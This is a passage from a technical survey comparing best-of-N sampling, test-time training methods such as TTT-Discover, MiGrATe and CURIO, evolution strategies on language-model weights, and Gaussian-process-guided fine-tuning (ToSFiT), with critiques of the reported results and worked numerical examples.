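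Best-of-N sampling explains some of the gains but not others. On the Erdős problem, it closed more than a third of the gap between the earlier AI record and the new one. On TriMul, none of the 25,600 samples came within three times the runtime of the best human program. A second experiment on TriMul separated the effect of training from the effect of building on earlier solutions. The table gives the best runtime in microseconds.

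| Training | No reuse | Mostly the best so far | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | not run | 2,061 |
| Average score | 5,329 | not run | 1,986 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | not run | not run | 1,484 |
| Entropic, β from the KL budget | 5,274 | 1,329 | 1,203 |

Without reuse, 50 steps of training brought almost no improvement. Reuse without training cut the runtime by more than half, and adding training to reuse helped much only with the entropic objective. These are single results on one task, but *HarnessTTT* (2026) also reports that an objective weighted towards the maximum did better than standard GRPO or an untrained model. It trains only the model that proposes changes to the search procedure. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest high-level changes and has a larger model write the code, which avoids the expense of training the larger model.

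Reusing earlier solutions can achieve most of the improvement without training the model. In Beck and colleagues' Hill Sampling experiments, a frozen 20-billion-parameter model repeatedly edited the best program so far and reached 0.380882 on the Erdős problem. That is about 87% of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve, with a model a sixth the size of TTT-Discover's.

### MiGrATe: old outputs in the training group

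*MiGrATe* uses 200 to 1,024 evaluations per problem. It keeps the GRPO objective, without the division by the standard deviation, but fills each group with new samples from the policy, earlier outputs drawn at random from the best few so far, and neighbours, which are variations the model writes when prompted with those earlier outputs. The loss treats all of them as answers to the plain task prompt, so the model learns to write the neighbours without seeing the earlier outputs.

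Reusing stored outputs helps most when good outputs are rare. If three new samples all score 0, their advantages are all 0 and plain GRPO provides no training signal. Adding a stored output that scored 0.6 raises the mean to 0.15, which gives the stored output an advantage of +0.45 and each new sample −0.15, with no new evaluation. The risk is that training reinforces the same stored output every time the program draws it.

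On Semantle, MiGrATe found 71% of the hidden words, compared with 45% for the neighbour prompt without training and 10% for plain GRPO. The gain was much smaller on ARC, a set of 400 grid puzzles in which the model writes a program for a rule shown by a few examples. MiGrATe solved 22.25% of these, compared with 20.75% for sampling from the untrained model and 17.75% for plain GRPO, with one run each. The best mixture also varied by task. Neighbours alone worked well on Semantle, while molecules needed a balanced mixture and ARC needed more new samples. Someone with a new problem would have to use evaluations to find out which mixture works best.

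### CURIO: a bonus for surprising tokens

Strong emphasis on the best outputs can make a policy abandon a direction before it has had time to improve. To counter this, *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover. A small network learns to predict the language model's next internal state from the current state and the token just drawn. A token gets the bonus if the prediction is worse than usual and the token wasn't the policy's most likely choice. The weight of the bonus falls during the run.

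With the same number of rollouts (25,600), CURIO scored higher than TTT-Discover on five of six mathematical tasks at all three model sizes and tied on circle packing. Scores were averaged over three runs. The largest gain was on a matrix-construction task, where CURIO scored 0.928 and TTT-Discover scored 0.785 with a 235-billion-parameter model. With the two smaller models, CURIO's score on that task was 3% to 4% higher.

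Some of the smaller gains may be noise. On the Erdős problem with an eight-billion-parameter model, CURIO averaged 0.380932 and its TTT-Discover control averaged 0.380995, but the original TTT-Discover run with that model also reached 0.380932. Feng and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and for most tasks they chose the bonus weight using trials on those same tasks. Their diversity measure compares the length, line count and characters of programs, so it doesn't distinguish new ideas from new layouts.

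In Feng and colleagues' control runs, TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 on all six mathematical tasks at the two model sizes where they ran both methods. Its lead over SimpleTES, a frozen-model search that reuses earlier solutions, was much narrower. On the matrix task with the smallest model, best-of-N scored 0.555, SimpleTES 0.578 and TTT-Discover 0.581.

### A study that favoured sampling

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion about training. The model was again gpt-oss-120b, first trained with GRPO on 80 GPU-programming tasks. Barnes then gave it five new tasks and 320 rollouts, used either as 64 independent samples per task or in training batches of 32 rollouts per task. The share of samples that were correct and faster than the reference rose from 37.5% to 42.5% after two training steps, then fell to 36.3%. Barnes attributes this to over-sharpening,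 in which the policy concentrates on mediocre programs that happened to succeed early.

The headline comparison is between the share of samples that succeeded in training, 30.6%, and the share of tasks on which best-of-64 had at least one success, 90%. These are different measures. Best-of-64 succeeded on 39.8% of samples, and the training run with a published breakdown had at least one success on all five tasks at every step.

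The decline is also uncertain. With 160 samples per step, chance alone moves the result by about three percentage points, and the result was back at 41.3% by step 5. A run with a learning rate ten times lower peaked at 55%, well above the untrained model. When Barnes trained on one task at a time, four of the five tasks peaked within two steps, but the fifth kept improving until step 4, rising from 37.5% to 56.3%.

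Barnes also tracked the probability the model assigned to 320 fixed programs during training, and concluded that it grew more confident about the worst ones. But the reported correlation between surprise and speed is negative and became more negative, which means the model tended to assign higher probability to faster programs. Either the sign is wrong or training improved the ranking. A transfer test gives better evidence of narrowing. After training on the first five tasks, the model's success rate on five others fell from 17.5% to 7.5%. This would be a serious fault in a model kept for other tasks, but it matters less in a search, which discards the model afterwards.

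The study also proposes picking the correct sample to which the model assigned the lowest probability, on the theory that expert code is rarer than ordinary code. This gave a program faster than the reference in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for the most likely sample and 59% for a random one. There were only ten cases, and the difference isn't statistically significant. The rule saves timing runs, but someone who can time every correct program would do better to keep the fastest.

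### Why the results disagree

TTT-Discover and Barnes's study both scored GPU programs by their speed, which is a dense score, and TTT-Discover reports best-of-25,600 results throughout. Barnes is therefore wrong to suggest that TTT-Discover succeeded because its scores were sparse, and to say that it lacked a matched best-of-N comparison.

The difference is how often the starting model succeeds. On Barnes's first five tasks, 16 samples were almost certain to include a program faster than the reference, so training had almost no room to improve on best-of-N by that measure. A dense score could still have shown whether training found a faster best program, but the pass mark records only whether a program beat the reference. On TriMul, success meant beating the best human result, and thousands of samples from the starting model fell far short.

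Best-of-N is hard to beat at small budgets because the first few samples help so much. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one search draws $n$ independent samples and another draws $m$ from the same model, the first has the better best output with probability $n/(n+m)$, for any continuous distribution of scores. A search with 10 samples therefore beats a search with 1 sample ten times in eleven. A search with 10,000 samples has the same chance of beating one with 1,000, but it needs 9,000 more evaluations instead of 9. Training is more likely to be worthwhile at these larger budgets, where improving the best output by sampling takes many more evaluations. Barnes allowed 64 rollouts per task, and TTT-Discover used 400 times as many.

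Barnes's runs also started every attempt from scratch and trained towards the average score. TTT-Discover tested this combination and found that it barely beats best-of-N even after 50 steps, and plain GRPO did no better than sampling on ARC. The three studies agree that training this way has little or no advantage over sampling.

It remains unclear whether the entropic objective and reuse would help at a few hundred evaluations. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover with 384 rollouts and measured the variety of algorithms in its correct programs. By epoch 5, that variety had fallen to 0.65 bits, the same as two kinds of program in a ratio of five to one, while a version with several adapters kept more than twice as much. So the entropic objective doesn't prevent diversity collapse at small budgets. Testing whether this collapse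 makes the best output worse would require running TTT-Discover, frozen-model reuse and best-of-N on the same problems at budgets from 64 to 25,600 evaluations.

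## Evolution strategies on the model's weights

An *evolution strategy* (ES) updates a model's weights without computing the gradients of log-probabilities that GRPO and the test-time training methods use. It adds random noise to all the weights, scores the altered model's outputs, and moves the original weights toward the noise that scored well. Evolutionary search, despite its similar name, changes the model's outputs and not its weights.

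### The algorithm

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, listed as one vector of $d$ numbers. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The program draws $N$ noise vectors $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_N$, taking every entry from a standard normal distribution.
2. It builds the altered model $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$ for each noise vector, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and records that model's average score $R_i$ on a batch of prompts.
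3. It converts the scores to z-scores $Z_i$ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. It updates the original weights with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\, \epsilon_i.$$

The z-score has the same formula as GRPO's advantage, but ES computes it for a whole model instead of a single rollout. ES explores by sampling weights at random, rather than sampling tokens as GRPO does.

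This example uses a model with two weights, $\theta = (0.50, 0.20)$, four noise vectors, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The scores are invented and match those in the GRPO example.

| Noise | Altered weights | Score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 0.3) | (0.38, 0.23) | 0.2 | −1 |
| (0.6, 0.9) | (0.56, 0.29) | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| (−0.3, −0.9) | (0.47, 0.11) | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| (0.9, −0.6) | (0.59, 0.14) | 1.0 | 1.67 |

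For the first weight, the products of z-score and noise are 1.2, −0.2, 0.1 and 1.5, which average 0.65. For the second weight, the average is −0.325. Multiplying by 0.05 gives a change of (0.033, −0.016), so the new weights are about (0.533, 0.184). The worst model contributed almost as much as the best one, because the update also moves the weights away from noise that produced low scores. The calculation doesn't use the original model's score, so the update would have been the same even if that model had scored 1.2, better than all four altered models.

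### Making it fit in memory

A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so storing 30 noise vectors of that size would take 420 gigabytes. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by storing only the random seed behind each noise vector, because the same seed always regenerates the same noise. The program adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, runs the model, then regenerates the noise and subtracts it. It also applies the final update one layer and one seed at a time. The only memory needed beyond that for inference is a temporary copy of one layer's noise.

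The altered models use *greedy decoding* (temperature 0), so differences in score come from the weights and not from random token sampling. There is no backpropagation, so the program doesn't have to store the intermediate results and optimiser records that gradient training needs. Several machines can share the work with little communication, since they exchange only seeds and scores.

Ordinary ES is still slow because graphics processors are efficient when many inputs share one set of weights, and ES gives every altered model its own. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which solves this with noise in the form of a LoRA adapter. For each weight matrix, EGGROLL draws two thin random matrices $A$ and $B$ of rank $r$ and uses $AB^\top/\sqrt{r}$ as the noise. At rank 1, the noise for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 random numbers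 instead of 16.8 million. All the altered models share the large multiplication by the original matrix, and each adds its own small correction.

The update adds up noise from the whole population, so even rank-1 noise can produce a full-rank update with 4,096 or more altered models. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of plain inference, about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES with large populations. On one processor, it handled 1,024 generations at once for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 64 for GRPO. Its results on an arithmetic puzzle were competitive.

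Using low-rank noise reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that rank-1 noise increases the sampling variance by only 0.098% at a matrix width of 4,096, assuming the score is locally close to linear. Their variant, LOO-ROLL, evaluates each noise direction once, whereas EGGROLL evaluates it twice, with opposite signs. In 14 comparisons at equal running time, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

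### The Countdown results and their baselines

Interest in ES for language models grew after Qiu and colleagues released the first version of their paper in September 2025. Their main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target. They trained seven models with ES, using a population of 30 and the same settings for every model ($\sigma = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.0005$), but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each one. In the headline result, on Qwen2.5-3B, ES reached 60.5% and GRPO 32.5%.

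The February 2026 version kept the ES results but added a second GRPO implementation and an implementation of Dr. GRPO. The table shows accuracy on Countdown in percent.

| Model | Best RL baseline, 2025 version | Best RL baseline, 2026 version | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
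| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES still has the highest score in every row, but its average lead fell from 14 points to 7. The first version also argued, based on the 0.5-billion-parameter result, that ES can teach small models for which reinforcement learning fails, but that gap is less than one point with the better baseline. Its claim that ES usually needs under 20% of the evaluations to match reinforcement learning also rests on the weaker baselines.

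The later version added mathematics benchmarks and makes more modest claims about them. The poster that Qiu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 describes the mathematics results as "competitive" with strong baselines and "a promising starting point". *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a post from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, uses similar wording and reports gains on ARC-AGI and Sudoku puzzles.

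### A replication with a stronger GRPO

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, January 2026) compared Qiu's ES code with a different GRPO implementation on two small models. The table gives the best validation accuracy in percent.

| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B: ES | Qwen2.5-1.5B: GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B: ES | Llama-3.2-1B: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
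| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within three to four points of GRPO. This is about right for seven of the eight comparisons, but GRPO led by 22 points on Countdown with the Llama model.

That exception helps explain the disagreement with Qiu and colleagues. Both groups got similar ES results for the Llama model, 16.8% and 15.2%, but the GRPO result rose from at most 14.9% to 37.6% in the replication. So at least for this model, the earlier lead for ES came from how well each group had implemented and tuned GRPO. The Qwen result is harder to interpret, because both methods scored much higher in the replication, which reported peak validation accuracy instead of accuracy on a final test.

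Hoy, Wang and Pan, in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (April 2026), again found ES ahead, using Qwen3-4B. After 300 iterations, ES beat GRPO on all four tasks, including by 78.6% to 74.5% on Countdown and by 74.0% to 68.8% on mathematics. But ES used far more evaluations. Each iteration ran 30 altered models on 200 prompts, for a total of 1.8 million scored answers, while GRPO made 20 passes over 200 prompts with eight rollouts each, for a total of 32,000. The comparison shows that ES can reach high accuracy, but it is not evidence for using ES when scoring many answers is impractical.

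### Forgetting and drift

Abdi and colleagues also used HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, to test whether training on Countdown damaged other abilities. ES had almost reached its best Countdown accuracy by iteration 200, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling with further training, eventually to about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. ES had changed nearly all of them, whereas about 95% of GRPO's changes were close to zero.

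Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the score, so nothing pulls the weights back when noise pushes them that way. After $T$ iterations the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}.$$

With their settings of $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and four billion weights, the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO had moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8 at the same points in training. The two methods moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, yet models on the straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves. ES therefore seems to make a small useful change along with a very large, mostly irrelevant one.

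The irrelevant part becomes harmful once it is large enough. When Hoy and colleagues moved the base model in a random direction, its general abilities declined in much the same way as along the ES direction. When they trained a model with ES on four tasks in sequence, 300 iterations per task badly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, and 100 iterations did much less harm. With 100 iterations, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, still fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while it rose slightly under GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions improved under ES and got worse under GRPO. A Llama model did less well with 100 iterations per task. Its Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% by the end of the sequence under ES, but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

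Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that large drift necessarily causes forgetting in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that a small share of the weight changes, the larger ones, accounted for the gain on the task, and that other abilities survived mostly intact under suitable training settings. They attribute the forgetting in earlier reports to overfitting to small training sets. Both earlier groups reused 200 examples for hundreds of iterations, so overfitting and drift grew together in their runs. The random-direction test shows that drift can do damage without any training data, but it doesn't show how much of the forgetting in those runs came from drift.

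Training length explains much of the disagreement in either case, and the simplest remedy is to stop once the score levels off. A smaller step size or a larger population also reduces drift, though none of this matters much in test-time training.

### Solution coverage

A search benefits from a model that can still produce many different solutions, and the evidence on this favours ES. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured Pass@K on mathematics for models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning usually had the higher single-try accuracy, but ES typically caught up at two tries and led by a growing margin with more. In several cases, the untrained model also overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning, as in the earlier debate about sharpening, but it never overtook the ES model.

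For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hayes and colleagues counted the problems that each method gained or lost relative to the base model.

| Benchmark | Gained: ES | Gained: RL | Lost: ES | Lost: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

ES therefore did not keep its variety simply by learning less. The model trained with reinforcement learning gave nearly the same wrong answer every time on more than a quarter of the problems it lost, so more samples would hardly have helped.

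Hayes and colleagues work in the same laboratory as Qiu, and for the larger models they compared their own ES training with reinforcement-learning models that other groups had released. Ba and colleagues, a separate team, trained models with both methods and found the same pattern, with GRPO gaining more in single-try accuracy on average and ES ahead at 16 and 32 tries. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. The dispute over which method is better at mathematics is therefore partly about how many answers the user will sample.

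These results are compatible with the reports of forgetting, because the coverage tests measure whether the model can still solve mathematics problems after training on mathematics, while the forgetting tests measure unrelated abilities.

### Why 30 samples can be enough

Earlier work used 10,000 or more altered models for networks with a few million weights. In a space of seven billion dimensions, 30 random directions should be nearly orthogonal to the gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggested at first that fine-tuning might depend on only a few underlying dimensions, but left the question open.

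Small random changes to a pretrained model's weights may often improve it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often accuracy improved. The share of changes that improved accuracy rose steadily with model size, though most of the improved models got better at one task and worse at others. Their method, RandOpt, tries thousands of random changes in a single round, without iterating, then keeps the best 50 models and takes a majority vote on each answer. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES. However, part of the gain came from better formatting of answers, and the vote requires running 50 models for every answer. Voting also has no obvious equivalent for proteins or molecules, because the models rarely produce the same output.

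The fact that many altered models beat the original can explain why ES starts well, but not why it keeps working. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tracked what share of altered models beat the original during training on Countdown and Sudoku. The share was sizeable at first and fell to about zero partway through, but the original model kept improving.

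Dailey and colleagues' explanation is that the update needs only the differences between the altered models' scores. In high dimensions, all the noise vectors have almost exactly the same length, so they do similar general damage, which subtracting the mean score removes. The remaining differences show which directions are less bad, and these tend to be the good ones. To check this, they applied 300 noise vectors at several sizes. Vectors that did relatively well at large sizes also tended to do relatively well at small sizes, where some of them improved the model.

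Averaging then does the rest. In a simple linear model of the score, the update moves a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient on average, whatever the population size. The sideways movement is about $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$, which for seven billion weights and 30 samples is roughly 15,000 times as far. This does little harm where the score is nearly flat in most directions, as Hoy's random-walk measurements suggest it is. With curvature included, the expected gain per update is roughly

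$$\alpha s - \frac{\alpha^2 c}{2N},$$

where $s$ is the slope that the scores can reveal through their noise, and $c$ is the total curvature, summed over all directions. The number of weights matters only through $c$. Suppose the first term is worth 1 point and the second would cost 6 points with a single sample. Then 6 samples give no gain, 30 give 0.8 points, and 300 give 0.98. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku runs, the measured gain per update did level off at a population of about 30.

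Two further tests support this account. Moving the weights along only the best of the 30 noise vectors, scaled to the length of a normal update, also improved the model, but clearly less than averaging did. Reducing $\sigma$ to a quarter or a tenth of its usual value produced altered models that beat the original, but training was much slower. With small noise, the differences between models are so small that the jaggedness of the score hides them. So even if every altered model does worse than the original, that is not a sign that $\sigma$ is too large.

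Sarkar and colleagues have a different theory, that the ES update approaches the true gradient as models grow, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. But if the score were truly linear around the original model, about half the altered models would beat it. Almost none did in Dailey's runs, so linearity cannot be the whole explanation at the noise levels people use. Ba and colleagues add that larger models need smaller populations, which fits both the abundance of good changes and the flatness of most directions. Small populations may be enough only for fine-tuning, since Sarkar and colleagues needed very large ones to train a language model from scratch, and used up to about a million.

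### What ES demands

ES needs write access to the weights and enough computing power to run inference many times. It doesn't need gradients, token probabilities or a surrogate, and the model doesn't have to follow instructions, so it could train ProtGPT2 directly. It can also train models whose weights are stored as integers, which are hard to train with backpropagation.

The main drawback of ES is the number of evaluations it needs. A Countdown run with 30 altered models, 200 questions and 500 iterations scores three million answers. Comparisons at equal computation can hide this, because ES skips the backward pass and uses the saved computation to generate more outputs. To equalise computation, Ba and colleagues used 32 altered models for ES and eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO. Replacing the backward pass with more evaluations is a good trade when a program checks answers for free, but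 not when each score requires an assay.

For a search on a single prompt, a budget of 500 evaluations allows only 16 updates with a population of 30. With greedy decoding, small changes to the weights may also leave the output unchanged. If all 30 models produce the same text, their scores give no signal for the update, as in a GRPO group with equal scores. The studies above measured accuracy and averaged scores over batches of questions, so they offer little evidence about single-prompt search. When evaluations are scarce, searching over a handful of weights with Bayesian optimisation is more practical.

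## Fine-tuning guided by a Gaussian process

Evolution strategies need thousands of scores to find a useful direction in which to change the weights, which is too many when each score requires an assay. A method can use fewer scores by fitting a surrogate model to the outputs scored so far and training the language model on the surrogate's predictions. Each new score then updates the predictions for many unscored outputs. A *Gaussian process* is a suitable surrogate because it also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

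### From scored outputs to predictions

A Gaussian process treats the unknown scores of all possible outputs as random variables with a joint normal distribution. Before the first evaluation, every output usually has the same expected score and uncertainty. A function called the *kernel*, $k(y, z)$, sets how strongly the scores of two outputs $y$ and $z$ vary together. Scoring one output then changes the predicted scores of the others, with the largest changes for the most similar outputs.

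Suppose every score has a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.2, and one output then scores 0.8 with no measurement noise. If an unseen output's score has correlation $\rho$ with the observed score, its predicted value becomes $0.5 + 0.3\rho$ and its standard deviation becomes $0.2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

| Correlation with the scored output | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
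| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With many scored outputs, the same calculation uses matrices. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which applies Gaussian processes to fine-tuning, gives the standard formulas. With a prior mean $\nu$ added, they are

$$\mu(y) = \nu + \mathbf{k}_y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(\mathbf{r} - \nu), \qquad \sigma^2(y) = k(y,y) - \mathbf{k}_y^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_y.$$

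Here $\mathbf{r}$ contains the observed scores, $\mathbf{k}_y$ contains the covariances between $y$ and the scored outputs, $K$ contains the covariances among the scored outputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The inverse matrix prevents near-duplicate outputs from counting as independent evidence.

The observed scores appear only in the first formula, so the uncertainty depends on which outputs the search has scored, not on the scores they received. A surprising score doesn't increase the uncertainty about similar outputs unless the program refits the kernel's overall scale.

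### Features for comparing texts

A *feature map* $\phi$ turns each text into a list of numbers, called features, which the kernel uses to compare texts. ToSFiT (Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning), introduced by Menet and colleagues in 2025, uses one of the simplest kernels, a multiple of the dot product $\phi(y) \cdot \phi(z)$. The predicted score is then a weighted sum of the features, and each evaluation reduces the uncertainty about the weights. With $d$ features, the program can store what it has learned in a $d$ by $d$ matrix, however many outputs it has scored. For the FAQ task, this matrix has about 66,000 entries.

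| Task | Features | How they relate to the score |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ refinement | First 256 numbers of the answer's embedding | The same embedding model computes the score |
| Protein search | Average of ProtGPT2's token embeddings, 1,280 numbers | The score is also an average, of weights for neighbouring amino acids |
| Quantum circuit design | 210 two-qubit measurements and a marker for invalid code | The score is a weighted sum of such measurements |

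These features predict the score unusually well. In *POETS*, Menet and colleagues describe the quantum task as "tailored to benefit" ToSFiT, because its true score is exactly linear in the features. The marker for invalid code also helps. All invalid circuits have the same features, so after observing one crash, the surrogate can predict the score of every other program that crashes.

A Gaussian process with a linear kernel can also become overconfident. Once the search has scored about as many well-spread outputs as there are features, the weights are almost fixed and the predicted uncertainty is close to zero for every output. The uncertainty shrinks even if the true score is not a weighted sum of the features, and in that case the search stops exploring while its predictions are still poor.

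The clearest evidence that the choice of features matters comes from chemistry. In *GOLLuM*, Ranković and Schwaller (2025) searched 3,955 reactions for high yields, using Gaussian processes with 14 different sets of fixed features. Success correlated strongly (0.92) with how smoothly the yield varied over the feature space, and less strongly with how accurately the process predicted yields. They then trained the embedding model during the search, adjusting it to make the observed yields more probable under the Gaussian process. After 50 rounds, this search had found 43% of the top 5% of reactions, compared with 24% for fixed language-model embeddings. ToSFiT uses fixed features, but Menet and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

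### Why ordinary Bayesian optimisation stalls on text

Bayesian optimisation uses an acquisition function to combine the surrogate's predicted score and its standard deviation into one number, then tests the input where that number is highest. GPTOpt uses expected improvement. Other choices include *probability of improvement*, which is the chance of beating the best score so far, and an *upper confidence bound*, which is the predicted score plus a fixed number of standard deviations.

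Suppose the best score so far is 0.85. Output A has a predicted score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and output B has a predicted score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The probability of improvement is 11% for A and 84% for B, so B ranks higher by that measure. But A ranks higher by an upper confidence bound set at the predicted score plus three standard deviations, which is 1.2 for A and 1.05 for B.

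These calculations are easy for two outputs, and Ranković and Schwaller's program could do them for every reaction on its list. Text is harder because the program must find the string with the highest value among all possible strings. With continuous inputs, it could follow the gradient of the acquisition function, but strings have no such gradient.

Limiting the search to outputs near the best one so far doesn't make it much easier. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (Dodds, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) considers a sequence of 256 letters from an alphabet of 20, which has 4,865 sequences within one substitution, about 11.8 million within two and 19 billion within three. At a million predictions per second, checking all the sequences within three substitutions would take over five hours, and checking all those within four would take about nine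 months. Most of this effort would be wasted on invalid sequences. In the paper's test problem, where certain letters may not stand next to each other, only 2.8% of the sequences within twelve substitutions of a valid one were valid.

One workaround is to generate a fixed pool of outputs with a language model and search only that pool. When Menet and colleagues tried this, the search quickly found a good output but could never leave the pool. Another is to train a generative model that maps strings to points in a continuous space and back, then optimise in that space. Ancilli, Wedenig and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisition Function-Guided Generation for Bayesian Optimization over Discrete Spaces*, point out that such a space must both decode to valid strings and make the score easy to predict, and that these requirements can conflict. The search can also drift to points that the model decodes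 unreliably.

Two methods from October 2026 define the surrogate over the original strings and use a frozen generator to propose candidates. GenTuRBO, from Dodds and colleagues, corrupts part of the best sequence so far and uses the generator to fill the gaps. It then uses the Gaussian process to select the proposals with the highest expected improvement. It corrupts more of the sequence after a success and less after a failure. On the test problem with forbidden neighbours, GenTuRBO beat a search that proposed random substitutions in 19 of 20 runs and tied in the other.

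Ancilli and colleagues instead sample outputs with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,a(y)$, the frozen generator's probability multiplied by the acquisition value. This distribution is the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective with $\log a(y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. Their sampler needs a generator with a continuous internal space, such as a diffusion model, so it doesn't apply directly to an ordinary language model. ToSFiT works with ordinary language models because it changes the model's weights and then generates candidates by ordinary sampling.

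### The probability of being best

ToSFiT gets its candidates by Thompson sampling. For a short list of outputs, the program can draw one random set of scores from the Gaussian process and test the output with the highest score in that draw. If A and B were the only outputs and their scores were independent, A would have the higher score, and so be tested, in about 7% of draws.

Thompson sampling never calculates these probabilities, but it has to compare all the outputs in every draw, which is as impossible for text as maximising an acquisition function. A language model, however, already samples strings from a probability distribution $\pi$. If training could make $\pi(y)$ equal to the probability that $y$ is the best output, every rollout would be a Thompson sample and no search over strings would be needed.

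Training needs an objective that leads to those probabilities. ToSFiT takes one from O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, who wrote it for problems with a short list of options. With normally distributed predictions it is

$$\mathcal{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mu(y) + \sigma(y)\sqrt{-2\ln \pi(y)}\Big].$$

The square root comes from a fact about normal distributions. If an event has probability $p$, then the expected score of $y$ given that event is at most $\mu(y) + \sigma(y)\sqrt{-2\ln p}$. For example, the top half of a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula gives a limit of 1.18. When the event is "$y$ is the best output", averaging this limit over all outputs, each weighted by its probability of being best, gives an upper limit on the expected score of the best output. The objective has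 this form, with the policy's probabilities in place of the true probabilities of being best.

### The objective by hand

Suppose the language model currently writes A about once in 3,000 rollouts ($\ln \pi = -8$) and B about once in seven ($\ln \pi = -2$).

| Output | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | $\ln \pi$ | $\sqrt{-2\ln\pi}$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −8 | 4 | 0.6 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4 |
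| B | 0.9 | 0.05 | −2 | 2 | 0.9 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.0 |

A has the higher value despite its lower predicted score, because its score is more uncertain and the model rarely writes A. Training therefore makes A more likely, which shrinks its bonus, so the objective doesn't push the policy towards A without limit. A fixed upper confidence bound, by contrast, gives an output the same bonus however often the model writes it.

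Evaluating A would settle the question much faster. Suppose A scores 0.55, so that $\mu$ moves to 0.55 and $\sigma$ drops to 0.01. A's value then falls to 0.59, and training makes A less likely. Outputs with similar features also lose value.

The optimal policy under this objective only approximates each output's probability of being best. If A and B were the only two outputs, the policy would produce A about 19% of the time, although A has only a 7% chance of being best. In this case, the policy explores more than exact Thompson sampling would.

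The bonus also depends on length, because a longer output has more token probabilities to multiply. If each token has probability one half, a 100-token output gets a bonus of 11.8 standard deviations and a 200-token output gets 16.7. Among outputs with equal predictions and uncertainty, training therefore favours the longer ones. Anyone using the method on outputs of varying length should check whether they get longer for this reason alone.

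### ToSFiT step by step

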